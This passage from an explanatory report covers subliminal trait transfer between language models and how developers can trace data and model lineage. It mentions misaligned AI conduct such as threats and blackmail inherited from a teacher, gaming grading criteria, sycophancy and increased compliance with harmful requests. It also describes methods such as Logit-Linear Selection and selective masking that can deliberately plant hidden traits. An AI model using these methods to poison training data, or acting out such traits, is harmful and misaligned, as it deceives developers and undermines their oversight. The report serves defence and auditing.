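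Other tokens can carry the trait too. For Qwen students that preferred dogs, the 10% of tokens that the best of these methods ranked highest produced the same effect as the whole dataset, but included only 20% of the divergence tokens. In the Allen Institute's Olmo model, the method seemed to find a completely different signal. The share of divergence tokens doesn't reliably predict how well the influence method can isolate the responsible data. The dog and elephant datasets had about the same share, but the method worked far better for dogs.

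Identifying divergence tokens locates much of the trait in the data, but it doesn't explain why learning to write 412 instead of 418 would make a model like cats.

### A steering vector in the student

Blank and colleagues try to answer this by looking inside the model. As a language model reads text, it keeps a long list of numbers, its activations, for each token, and every layer adds to the list. Researchers can change the model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to the activations at some layer, which they call steering. Blank and colleagues measured the average difference that the cat prompt makes to the activations:

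v_teacher = average of (activations with the cat prompt − activations with a neutral prompt)

They then measured the average change in the student's activations from fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers, and called this v_student. The two vectors became more similar as training went on. Training on numbers from an unprompted teacher produced almost no similarity.

The similarity between the vectors could still be a side effect, so the researchers intervened on both. When they removed v_teacher from a prompted teacher's activations as it wrote numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When they dropped the prompt and added v_teacher instead, the preference passed to the student. Resetting the trained student's activations along v_student to their original values removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour. Adding v_student to the original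 model, without any training, made it name the animal much more often. A single direction therefore accounts for much of the effect, but not all of it.

This would explain how a trait can pass through numbers. A vector that makes a model talk fondly about cats also shifts its choice of numbers, in meaningless ways specific to that model. A student with the same weights can reproduce these shifts by learning the vector, which also makes it fond of cats. A different model would need a different vector to produce the same numbers, so it would not pick up the trait. Consistent with this, Blank and colleagues found that each model's vectors helped to predict its own numbers more reliably than another model's. Students even learned random vectors from their teachers, though these had no recognisable effect on behaviour.

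The theory also predicts which traits transfer. In a test of 16 animals, students usually acquired preferences for the animals whose vectors could steer the original Qwen model. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no steering effect, and those preferences did not transfer. The peacock vector steered the model strongly, but the preference transferred only when the researchers trained for ten passes through the data instead of two. However, in a small model, Pythia-160M, Tang and colleagues could no longer detect a link between steering and transfer once they controlled for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal. Steering may therefore predict transfer only because both reflect the strength of the teacher's preference.

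Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the connection between cats and numbers is accidental or reflects learned associations, such as a cat-lover writing more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken transfer that depends on learned associations and strengthen transfer that depends on accidental connections. With noise, the change in preference was 1.9 times as large in Google's Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B. This supports the accidental explanation, though Hadley and Gultepe tried only one form of the noise test and caution that noise may not be the main factor in an unaltered model.

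Hadley and Gultepe's other results conflict with those of Blank and colleagues. When a steering vector made the teacher love cats, the student learned to imitate that vector. When a prompt created the preference, the student acquired it at least as well in some cases, but its activations showed little sign of the cat vector. Part of the disagreement may come from how the vector was defined. Hadley and Gultepe built theirs from requests to talk about different animals, whereas Blank and colleagues used the cat prompt itself. This difference less easily explains a second test, in which Hadley and Gultepe froze the student's weights and trained only a steering vector on the numbers, leaving it free to take any direction. This worked better than LoRA when the numbers came from a steered teacher, but produced no reliable transfer when they came from a prompted one. They argue that a prompt changes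 every layer of the teacher, and that one vector at one layer can't always reproduce those changes. The choice of models may also matter, since Blank and colleagues ran their main interventions on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, whereas Hadley and Gultepe used Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Blank and colleagues also found that transfer in language models needed an adaptive training algorithm such as Adam, and had no principled explanation for this. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in Pythia-160M with plain gradient descent on all the weights, so the requirement is not general. The change inside the student can also depend on the conversation. Nief and colleagues trained students under Qwen's standard system prompt, which contains the model's name. Applying the LoRA addition only at the tokens of that name recovered most of the preference, while applying it everywhere except those tokens nearly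 eliminated it. A vector that represents "loves cats" does not by itself explain why the preference depends on the word "Qwen".

The steering-vector and entangled-token explanations may be compatible. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that almost all of the token effect it measured came from one internal direction, which the output layer turned into token probabilities. The steering account would then describe the direction, and the entanglement account would describe how the output layer converts it into token probabilities.

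### Drift along a trait direction

Liu and colleagues ask how thousands of nearly uninformative examples add up to a change in behaviour. They give each of the teacher's answers a score, the preference gap:

G = log P(answer with the trait prompt) − average log P(answer with neutral prompts)

If a model gives a list of numbers a log-probability of −20 with the owl prompt and −22 with neutral prompts, the gap is 2, and the owl prompt makes that list about 7.4 times as likely. The gap can be negative for a single answer, but its average over answers written with the owl prompt equals an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences. That average is never negative, and it is positive whenever the prompt changes the teacher's answers.

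Each answer then moves the student slightly along a trait direction, which Liu and colleagues calculate from the model's own reaction to the trait prompt. The total drift after training is

drift = accumulated preference signal + everything else

The drift is certain to be positive if the signal is larger than the size of the remainder. The equation doesn't determine which of the two is larger, so evidence that the drift is positive has to come from experiments.

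Liu and colleagues first measured how one training step on a single answer moved the student. The answer's gap predicted this movement poorly, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27 across two models and two traits. They then sorted the answers by gap into ten groups, trained a student on each for 200 steps, and compared each group's average gap with its student's drift. These correlations were between 0.77 and 0.85. Some of this increase is expected, because averages over large groups are less noisy than single answers. Still, the result shows that a dataset can push a student steadily in one direction even when the effect of any single example is nearly unpredictable.

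Behaviour followed the same pattern in Qwen. Students trained on the answers with the largest gaps acquired the owl preference much more often than those trained on the answers with the smallest gaps, and the malicious trait also varied with the gap. In Llama 3.1, only students trained on the top group of owl answers differed noticeably from the rest, and the malicious trait hardly varied. Penalising movement along the trait direction during training sharply reduced transfer in Qwen, which is stronger evidence that drift is a cause.

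However, drift and behaviour don't always change together. Llama students of a whale-loving teacher drifted clearly in the whale direction, but they named whales in 0.61% of their answers, compared with 0.47% before training. In one experiment with Gemma and tigers, choosing training examples by their gap slightly raised the preference for tigers but lowered the drift. A single direction doesn't capture everything that determines the student's answers, and the theory doesn't specify how much drift should visibly change them.

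### Compatible output heads

The theorem shows that identical starting weights are enough to align the student's first step with the teacher's, but Brockers and colleagues found a case in which they are not necessary. They built on an experiment by Cloud and colleagues that used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a small network with two output layers, or heads. The class head gives a score for each possible digit, and the auxiliary head produces several meaningless outputs.

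The teacher learns to classify digits through its class head. The student then learns to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. This training includes no digits and leaves the student's class head unchanged, yet the student then classifies many digits correctly through that head. With only one auxiliary output and enough noise images, its accuracy reached about 83%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

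To find out what the two networks must share, Brockers and colleagues replaced parts of the student's starting weights with new random ones:

| Part of the student with new random weights | Result |
|---|---|
| One or both hidden layers | Weaker transfer, which recovered with enough auxiliary outputs |
| Auxiliary head | Transfer severely reduced |
| Class head | Accuracy no better than guessing |

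Transfer also occurred when the student had one layer more or fewer than the teacher, or a different kind of architecture, as long as both of its heads matched the teacher's. Brockers and colleagues conclude that the heads matter more than the hidden layers. If both networks pass their internal features through the same auxiliary head, the student can match the teacher's outputs only by developing similar features, and a matching class head then turns those features into the right digits. In the two-weight example, this would mean training the second student until its representation of the trait input resembled the teacher's.

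An identical start for teacher and student was not always sufficient either. When Brockers and colleagues made the last hidden layer very wide, the teacher still classified digits well but the student's accuracy collapsed. Random noise in training had moved the student's auxiliary head away from the teacher's.

The implications for language models, which have one output layer for the whole vocabulary, are less clear. Brockers and colleagues suggest that number tokens could act as the auxiliary head and animal tokens as the class head, but they did not test this. *Channel Location* offers some support, reporting that language models with different initial weights develop a similar way of turning internal states into tokens. If so, separately trained models could be compatible enough for some traits to pass between them. Tang and colleagues observed transfer between small language models with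 different initial weights.

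## Where the poisoning comparison holds and where it fails

Clean-label poisoning and unintended trait transfer both change a model through training data that looks harmless. In most other respects they differ.

| | Clean-label poisoning | Unintended trait transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Who intends the effect? | An attacker | Nobody |
| Does anyone optimise the examples? | Yes, usually against one or more networks | No, the teacher simply answers prompts |
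| How many examples? | From one to several hundred in most image experiments | Usually 10,000 or more in the number experiments |
| What changes? | The answer to one chosen input | A general tendency |
| What must the two models share? | Usually the same weights for feature collision, much less for MetaPoison | Usually the same starting weights for numbers, sometimes less for prose |
| Does checking single examples help? | Reading them rarely does, but comparing their features often does | Mainly when the trait shows in the text |

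Training works the same way whether or not anyone intends a trait to transfer, though intent matters for blame and for defence. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes deliberately transferring positive sentiment towards Catholicism, New York City or Stalin through normal-looking text, even between model families. An attacker could therefore use trait transfer as poisoning.

### The same data in a different model

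In both data poisoning and trait inheritance, the effect of a training example depends on the model that trains on it. Bullseye Polytope's poisoned images usually worked on the attacker's own network but rarely on one with the same architecture and different weights. Similarly, a teacher's number lists mostly failed to pass its preference to a different model. A reviewer can therefore confirm that an image shows a dog, or that a list contains only numbers, and still know little about how training on it will affect a particular network.

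Whether a student picks up a trait also depends on its other training data. Clarke and colleagues told a Qwen3-8B teacher to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. No list contained a German word. A student trained on these lists never answered in German, and training on twenty times as many produced German in at most 4% of answers. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the instruction to the original 5,000. A student trained on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

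As with the old bird names, the contrast with the clean lists tied the behaviour to the name. Clean data can also tie a behaviour to a system prompt. Clarke and colleagues trained students on examples of a model gaming its grading criteria, all under one unusual system prompt. When clean examples under a normal prompt replaced 80% of this data, the rate of misaligned answers under the unusual prompt rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

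Such a contrast could arise without an attacker. In the running example, T might have written all its answers under a system prompt that the team's other data lacks. A trial run on T's answers alone could then fail to reveal a trait that appears once the team mixes in the other data.

### A solved collision and a weak bias

A poisoner who uses feature collision crafts each poison by solving an optimisation problem, and so knows much about the outcome before the victim trains a model. Each poison shifts the model strongly in a chosen direction, so one can be enough when the feature extractor is frozen.

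Without any such calculation, a teacher's trait makes some answers slightly more likely than they would otherwise be. Training on thousands of answers moves the student in small steps, many of them away from the trait. Suppose that each answer moves the student toward the trait by 0.05 on average, with random variation of about 1 from answer to answer. After 100 answers, the expected movement is 5 and the typical random error is 10, so the trait's effect is hard to detect. After 10,000 answers, the expected movement is 500 and the typical error is only 100, because the expected movement grows in proportion to the number of answers and the error grows with its square root. These figures are invented, and real training steps are not independent, but Liu and colleagues found the same contrast between single answers and large groups.

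This difference affects what an inspector can find. Just looking at the data sometimes exposes a poison. When Zhu and colleagues made feature-collision poisons that had to match a target fish on many networks at once, a fish's tail was visible in one picture of a hook and almost a whole fish in another. Comparing features works better, and deleting a few poisons can stop the attack.

There may be no particular answers from T that cause the trait. Weckbecker and colleagues found a case in which a tenth of the tokens accounted for the whole effect, but they needed the student's gradients to identify them. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters*, observe that using a language model to judge documents can work well when the behaviour is obvious in them, but that detection becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset.

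### Selecting real examples

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich et al., 2026) introduced Logit-Linear Selection, a method that lies between poisoning and ordinary trait transfer. The method uses preference data, in which each prompt comes with two answers, one marked as better. Training on this data raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

The researchers write no new examples and alter none. They choose a trait prompt, such as "You really love owls", and use a language model, here called the selector, to score every pair:

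score = [log P(better, with trait prompt) − log P(worse, with trait prompt)] − [log P(better) − log P(worse)]

Suppose the selector gives the better answer a log-probability of −40 and the worse one −42, a margin of 2. With the trait prompt, the values become −41 and −46, a margin of 5. The pair's score is the increase in the margin, 3, even if both answers are about something unrelated to the trait, such as tax returns. The researchers keep the pairs with the highest length-adjusted scores and train a student on them without the trait prompt.

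*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) describes the main experiments. The team used OLMo2-7B-Instruct to score examples from Tulu 2.5, a standard collection of preference data for training helpful assistants, and kept the top tenth. When the trait was a love of some animal, they removed every example that mentioned the animal. When the trait was answering in another language, they used only English examples. Depending on the trait prompt, the resulting students mentioned the animal in answers on general topics (one answer about personal budgeting included a warning about "the elephant in the bushes"), replied in the other language, or took on the persona of an evil ruler.

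The selected data also affects models other than the one that selected it. Hu and colleagues used a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, to pick 25,000 pairs that favoured sycophancy or misalignment from a set of 740,000. They then trained that model and four others, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the selected pairs. This strengthened the trait compared with both the original models and models trained on randomly chosen pairs.

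Aden-Ali and colleagues explain these effects by an approximation. A model's log-probability for an answer r to a prompt p, under a system prompt s, is roughly the inner product of two vectors:

log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Both vectors have around 10,000 entries, far fewer than the number of possible combinations of text. The first, φ, depends only on the system prompt, and the second, ψ, depends only on the prompt p and the answer r. Adding the trait prompt therefore changes the log-probability by about v · ψ(p, r), where v is φ with the trait prompt minus φ without it.

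Most examples have nothing to do with owls, yet nearly all have a small positive or negative inner product with v. Training on them has little net effect on the trait if the positive and negative values balance. But if someone keeps only the examples with positive values, their sum points along v, and training moves the model roughly where the trait prompt would have moved it. The method works better with preference data because ordinary SFT examples tend to be less varied and to already point towards some other behaviour.

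The explanation is less secure for transfer between models. The theorem Shetty presents assumes that the selector is close to the student's starting model. For other students, the lecture notes *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026) add the working hypothesis that different models have similar ψ vectors. Taken literally, that would also let number lists carry preferences between models, which they mostly fail to do. Models may respond more similarly to ordinary prose than to arbitrary numbers. The selected pairs may also contain faint traces of the trait, since deleting every mention of elephants does not remove a fondness for wildlife metaphors. *Subliminal Effects (2026)*, slides from a Stanford reading group, lists the role of this low-dimensional structure as an open question.

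Logit-Linear Selection resembles poisoning because someone chooses the examples to produce an intended effect. That effect is a general tendency, as in trait transfer, and it builds up from thousands of examples that each have a weak influence. The method shows that data can have a hidden effect even when no examples are altered and the models don't share a checkpoint.

It also shows that knowing who wrote each example is not enough, because the effect can come from which examples are kept. Honest teams also select examples, and if the team in the running example kept only the answers that T rated highest, it might favour answers that lean towards T's trait. These experiments tested deliberate selection, so the size of the accidental risk is unknown.

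### Random numbers without a teacher

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, did away with the teacher. They took 19,990 prompts that ask for a list of numbers to be continued, and filled the replies with random numbers between 0 and 999 from an ordinary random-number generator. They then changed a model's favourite animal as follows:

1. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on all the numbers, which left its preference for elephants almost unchanged.
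2. Using this student's gradients, they estimated how far learning each number would push it towards naming the elephant instead of 16 other animals.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the same lists, but masked the most anti-elephant numbers, meaning that they left those numbers out of the training loss.

The original model named the elephant in 17% of its answers. The new student, trained with 27% of the numbers masked, named it in 80%. Masking the most pro-elephant numbers instead reduced the rate to almost zero, and masking numbers at random left it at about 18–21%. The procedure that raised the elephant rate also raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54%, but rarely chosen animals such as snakes and dragons reached only 6–8%.

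As in ordinary trait transfer, the effect came from many small contributions rather than a few special numbers. Long and Paulo ranked the numbers from most pro-elephant to most anti-elephant and masked one tenth of the ranking at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily from 1% to 50% as the masked tenth moved from the pro-elephant end to the anti-elephant end.

Like feature collision, the method depends on exact weights. The most effective numbers differed between models, even those trained with the same recipe but different random seeds or data orders. They also changed during training. When Long and Paulo ranked the numbers using the original model instead of the trained student, masking the anti-elephant numbers raised the rate only to 25–28%.

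Long and Paulo don't know why the method works, but it gives the clearest evidence that a model's response to data need not come from any message in the data. The numbers were randomly generated, so their source had no preference for elephants to pass on. The link between numbers and elephants was in the model's weights, and the researchers exploited it by choosing which numbers to use.

The random masks are also relevant to an honest pipeline, because they discarded data without regard to the trait and did not create a preference. Creating one required a systematic bias, which Long and Paulo introduced by calculation and which the teacher introduces in ordinary subliminal learning.

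### Lessons for an honest pipeline

The team in the running example can learn from poisoning research not to assume that clean data is safe. T's data can be harmful even though its answers are correct and well formatted, just as the dog pictures were harmful despite their correct labels. The team has to judge the data together with the checkpoint it will train and the other data it will add. An ordinary accuracy test is not enough, because a student that makes threats can still write good code.

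The lesson about exact weights partly carries over. Sharing a design did little to help image poisons work, and Long and Paulo's numbers changed with the random seed, so the team should record which checkpoint each model came from. But different weights do not guarantee safety. Poisons prepared on several networks often worked on unseen ones, and data chosen by Logit-Linear Selection affected models from other families.

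Searching for a few bad examples, a defense against poisoning, works poorly against inherited traits. Google DeepMind studied traits that survived filtering in a realistic pipeline and could not identify the exact data responsible. The figure of 250 poisoned documents can't be used to estimate how many of T's answers it takes to pass on a trait, because each of those documents openly taught the backdoor. The team can't rely on dilution either. It strengthened the effect in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, although those depended on a distinguishing feature such as a name.

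An honest team also has advantages that a poisoner's victim lacks. An attacker can study a filter and design examples to get past it, but nobody has tuned T's answers to do so. A measure that an attacker could defeat may therefore still be useful. The team can test S for a general readiness to make threats, whereas the victim of a clean-label attack would have to guess which fish the attacker chose. The team also controls the source of the data and can have a different teacher answer the same prompts. For some small sets of prompts, Google DeepMind found that switching teachers removed date confusion and blackmail, while dropping the prompts did not.

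## Recording and checking where models and data came from

Before T writes any answers, the team should establish exactly which checkpoint T descends from and which one S will start from, since some traits pass much more easily between models with a shared base. The team should then record how T produces each answer, so that it can trace a trait that turns up in S months later. OpenAI's search for the source of its models' goblin metaphors is a good guide to what such a record should include.

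### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to check for those words too. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time, and OpenAI traced the cause only after a bigger rise with GPT-5.4.

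Most of ChatGPT's goblin mentions came from conversations in which the user had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a system prompt describing a playful, nerdy mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt was only part of the explanation. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning with a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problems without those words.

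OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but over the course of training, mentions of goblins without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI then searched the SFT data for its next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples containing the two words. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also turned out to be tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

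OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. That model never had that personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes OpenAI's stopgap for its coding tool, Codex, which was an instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

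OpenAI's measurements showed that mentions of goblins were concentrated in Nerdy answers, that the reward favoured them, and that they rose in parallel without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI inferred that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training. It also proposed a feedback loop in which a model rewarded for goblins writes more of them, developers reuse its answers as SFT data, and the next round of training strengthens the habit. The goblins in GPT-5.5's SFT data fit this explanation, but OpenAI did not report training a matched model without them. GPT-5.5 may have picked up the habit from reused answers, from the reward, or from both.

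A teacher's record should list its training stages in order, because the effect of one stage can depend on the stages before it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used SFT to make small models mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested them under others. Averaged over three training prompts, goblins appeared in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% under the others. The researchers also tested a model they had first trained to mention goblins with no system prompt. That earlier training alone put goblins in 46.4% of answers under the other prompts, and later training under a single prompt raised this to 68.0%.

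### What to record for each answer

The table shows an invented record for one of T's 20,000 answers.

| Information | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Office set 2, no. 7,412: "Draft a reply to a supplier who has missed three deadlines" | Having another teacher answer the same prompt |
| Teacher's weights | Base B, hash a3f9…; LoRA adapter T-4, hash 51be… | Identifying the exact teacher and its relation to S |
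| Teacher's training, in order | SFT on office set 1, then reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers and for finishing tasks despite obstacles | Finding possible causes of the trait |
| System prompt | "You are a capable office assistant." | Checking whether the prompt brought out the trait |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, seed 88213 | Generating the answer again |
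| Filters | Correctness v3: passed. Legibility v1: passed. Offensive language v5: score 0.02, limit 0.50 | Checking what the filters could have missed or favoured |
| Later edits | None | Separating T's writing from anyone else's |
| Used to train | S, run 12, starting from B | Finding every affected model |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. It identifies a model more reliably than a name does, since a team may call several successive adapters "T". But nobody can rebuild a model from its hash, so the team also has to keep the weights. If the teacher is a commercial model behind an API, the team cannot see the weights and can only record the model's name, version and date of use.

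A higher temperature makes a model pick less likely tokens more often, and top-p excludes the least likely ones. With both settings, the seed for the random choices, and the same software and hardware, the team can repeat T's answer. Zhao and colleagues published most of these details for their goblin data: the model that wrote it, the system prompt, the temperature, the top-p and the rule that every answer had to contain a goblin.

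The team should save the full text of the system prompts it uses to train S, as well as those it gives T, even when they look trivial. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the model also mentioned them in 39.4% of its answers under other prompts. Across 120 fine-tuned models, behaviour tended to spread further when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its usual one.

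The record should also include the answers the team discards and the reason for each rejection. Logit-Linear Selection showed that selection alone can give a dataset a hidden effect, and nobody can study the selection afterwards if the team keeps only the chosen answers. Most entries are the same for the whole batch, so the team can keep the record small by storing them once and linking each answer to them.

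### Tracing a trait with the record

A record of where data came from helps a team trace a problem after it appears. Even a perfect record would not have stopped T from passing on its threats, because it doesn't change the data. Suppose S makes threats in testing. The team can see from the record that T was the teacher and B was the shared base, and run the same test on both. If T makes threats and B does not, the team should look at T's own training, starting with the reward for finishing tasks despite obstacles. It can also find every other model that learned from T's answers, including any still in training, as GPT-5.5 was. Because the team kept the prompts, it can also replace T's answers with another model's and see whether the threats disappear.

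Olmo 3 is one of the few models about which outsiders have this much information. In September 2026, Ai2, which built the model, described how the interpretability company Goodfire had investigated a fault in its training. Preference training had improved Olmo's general abilities but made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as a request for dangerous instructions framed as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the change to individual examples in which the preferred answer encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. The researchers could then alter the data and measure the effect against Ai2's official checkpoints. They also found a change that testers would be unlikely to look for, a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

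In that case the harmful examples openly encouraged compliance. If T's threats reached S through sorting functions or number lists, the team might find no suspicious-looking examples, but it would still know which teacher to replace.

*DebugLM* (2026) describes building provenance into a model by training it to name the dataset behind a response when a developer asks. The developer can also add a dataset's tag to a prompt, which makes the model refuse to answer if the prompt relates to that dataset. This suits behaviour tied to a recognisable subject. It seems less promising for an inherited trait, because a scenario in which S threatens a manager may look nothing like the training answers that gave S the trait.

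### Testing weights for a common origin

Developers on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, can name the model they started from, but the site neither requires nor checks this. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of the models there don't document which model they came from. A team that downloads its teacher or student may therefore have to run tests to find out.

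In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models began from separate random weights. Their method relies on the order of the hidden units, the small processing elements inside each layer. Reordering a layer's units, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's output, and random initialisation makes every order equally likely. So if two models began separately, unit 17 in one would resemble unit 17 in the other only by chance, whereas the two units usually remain similar if both models descend from one checkpoint, even after a lot of fine-tuning.

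The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar available unit in the other, then measures how well the pairing preserves the original order:

r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and dᵢ is the distance between unit i's position and its partner's. With five units, r is 1 if every unit matches its own counterpart and 0.9 if two neighbours swap places. For unrelated models, r is close to 0. Real layers have thousands of units, so even a modest r is very unlikely to arise by chance, and the researchers can calculate the exact probability. The test still worked on Llemma, which is Llama 2 trained on a further 750 billion tokens.

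This version requires both models to have the same architecture, and a developer could defeat it by shuffling the units to hide a model's origin. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues therefore devised another version that first aligns the units by how they respond to inputs. It gives no exact probabilities, but it works across architectures. They used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

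A positive result shows that two models share some of their initial weights, but not whether they diverged before or after pretraining, so it cannot by itself establish that they share a base checkpoint in the strict sense.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, compares a model with a database of known bases. It reads only 100–300 megabytes of a model that might take up 15 gigabytes, always from the same positions so that the samples are comparable. In one check, a compressed copy of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool reports a tie when two candidates are too similar to tell apart, as can happen with versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral-7B. That would be a problem for a team that needs to identify the exact checkpoint. *Who Built This Model?* (2026), which proposes another weight-based method, also warns that existing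 approaches fail to distinguish models in many lineage comparisons.

### Testing outputs for a common origin

If a model is available only through an API, a tester has to work from its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give a suspect model and its possible parent the same random prompts and count how often they produce the same next token. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the researchers check how often the suspect agrees with several control models. If, for example, the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 60% of prompts and with no control on more than 40%, that is good evidence, with enough prompts, that it descends from that parent. The test becomes less sensitive after heavy fine-tuning. Nikolić and colleagues note that a large organisation could use it internally to find which of its products rely on a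 model with a newly discovered fault.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions instead. It selects 40 questions for which the source model confidently chooses the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, preferring mistakes that an unrelated model does not make. A suspect model that repeats many of these mistakes probably shares the source's lineage. Selecting the questions requires the source model's token probabilities, but testing the suspect requires only its text output.

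### Identifying the model that wrote the data

Weight tests don't show whether one model was distilled from another. In Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues' test, a student counts as independent of another model if the two started from different random weights, even if the student was trained on that model's answers. Finding the source of a student's training data requires other evidence, such as writing style.

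*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a method that looks for a teacher's grammatical patterns in its student's answers. SCOUT counts sequences of three to five parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun, and ignores those that all the candidate teachers use at similar rates. It then checks whether the student's writing is unusually close to one candidate's, compared with how close the candidates are to each other. The researchers tested it on 12 public models descended from Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Ten of the 12 had since been trained further without new answers from R1, but R1's style was still detectable.

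DistillDetect, another method in the comparison, measures how a student's token probabilities have changed since an earlier checkpoint. It identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 models when that checkpoint was the original Qwen base and the prompts were mathematical. It identified only three when the checkpoint came from just after distillation. A team that discards its starting weights may therefore be unable to check where a student's training data came from.

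A student's writing style can reveal its teacher's model family without identifying the exact teacher. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) reports that its method attributed the writing of two students to GPT, their teacher's family, although one student was built on Qwen and the other on Llama. Jang and colleagues warn that successive releases of a model may write too similarly to tell apart. If the team had made ten fine-tuned versions of B, a style test would probably not reveal which one had taught S to make threats.

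### Access and error rates

| Test | What the tester needs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues | Weights of both models | Found all 69 related pairs among 210 |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of the weights | Found 13 of 13 parents, with no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from both models and from controls | 90–95% of reported matches were correct, and the test found 80–90% of related models |
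| Zhang and colleagues | Token probabilities from the source, text from the suspect | Found 87.8% of related pairs with 1% false positives |
| Jang and colleagues | Text from the student and candidate teachers | Named R1 for all 12 descendants and for neither of two original Qwen bases |

These results come from different sets of models, so they are not directly comparable. Nikolić and colleagues' test found only 19.4% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate when Zhang and colleagues ran it on their own benchmark. Many of the models in that benchmark received prompts in different formats, which made the older methods less accurate. When every model received plain text prompts, the best older method found 81.6% of related pairs and Stemma found 89.8%.

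Even a low error rate can mislead someone who checks many models. If a company screens 500 models, of which five descend from a faulty one, Zhang and colleagues' rates imply about four correct matches and five false ones. Zero errors in 107 pairs does not rule out a 1% false-positive rate, since a test with that rate would produce the same result about a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining their test with documentation and development records rather than relying on it alone.

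A failure to find a match proves even less. Jang and colleagues' method can return no teacher, which means only that the evidence favours none of the candidates. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) observes that most leading models may already have learned from one another, so the true teacher is often uncertain too.

### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain, including a section on synthetic data. The developer must state whether it trained the model on another AI model's output, including through distillation or AI feedback in reinforcement learning. If so, it must name any generating model that is on the market and link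 to that model's summary. For other generating models, including its own unreleased ones, it must provide some information, such as a general description of their training data where this is known and necessary to protect people's legal rights.

According to the notice, enforcement of the rules starts on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

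A summary that met these requirements would not be enough to trace a trait. The template has no entries for the teacher's exact checkpoint, system prompts, sampling settings or rewards. OpenAI could have reported that an in-house model wrote some of its training data without mentioning the Nerdy personality. The developer must name the model it started from only if that model is already on the EU market. If the team had never released B, a reader would not learn that T and S share a base. The synthetic-data section also excludes the use of AI to clean or enrich data. A developer might reasonably take this to cover filtering, even though the choice of examples can itself pass on a trait.

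The Commission designed the template mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, and limited the detail to protect trade secrets. Still, if a developer's summary names a commercial teacher with a known unwanted trait, outside testers can know to check the student for it.

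## Choosing a teacher: same base, related model or another family

The teacher T and the student S both descend from the base model B, and hidden traits pass most easily between models that share a base. The team could instead use a teacher from another family to answer the 20,000 prompts. Whether this would protect S depends mainly on the kind of data. Traits hidden in lists of numbers seldom pass between models with different weights, but ordinary answers can carry traits from one family to another.

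### Number lists between chat models

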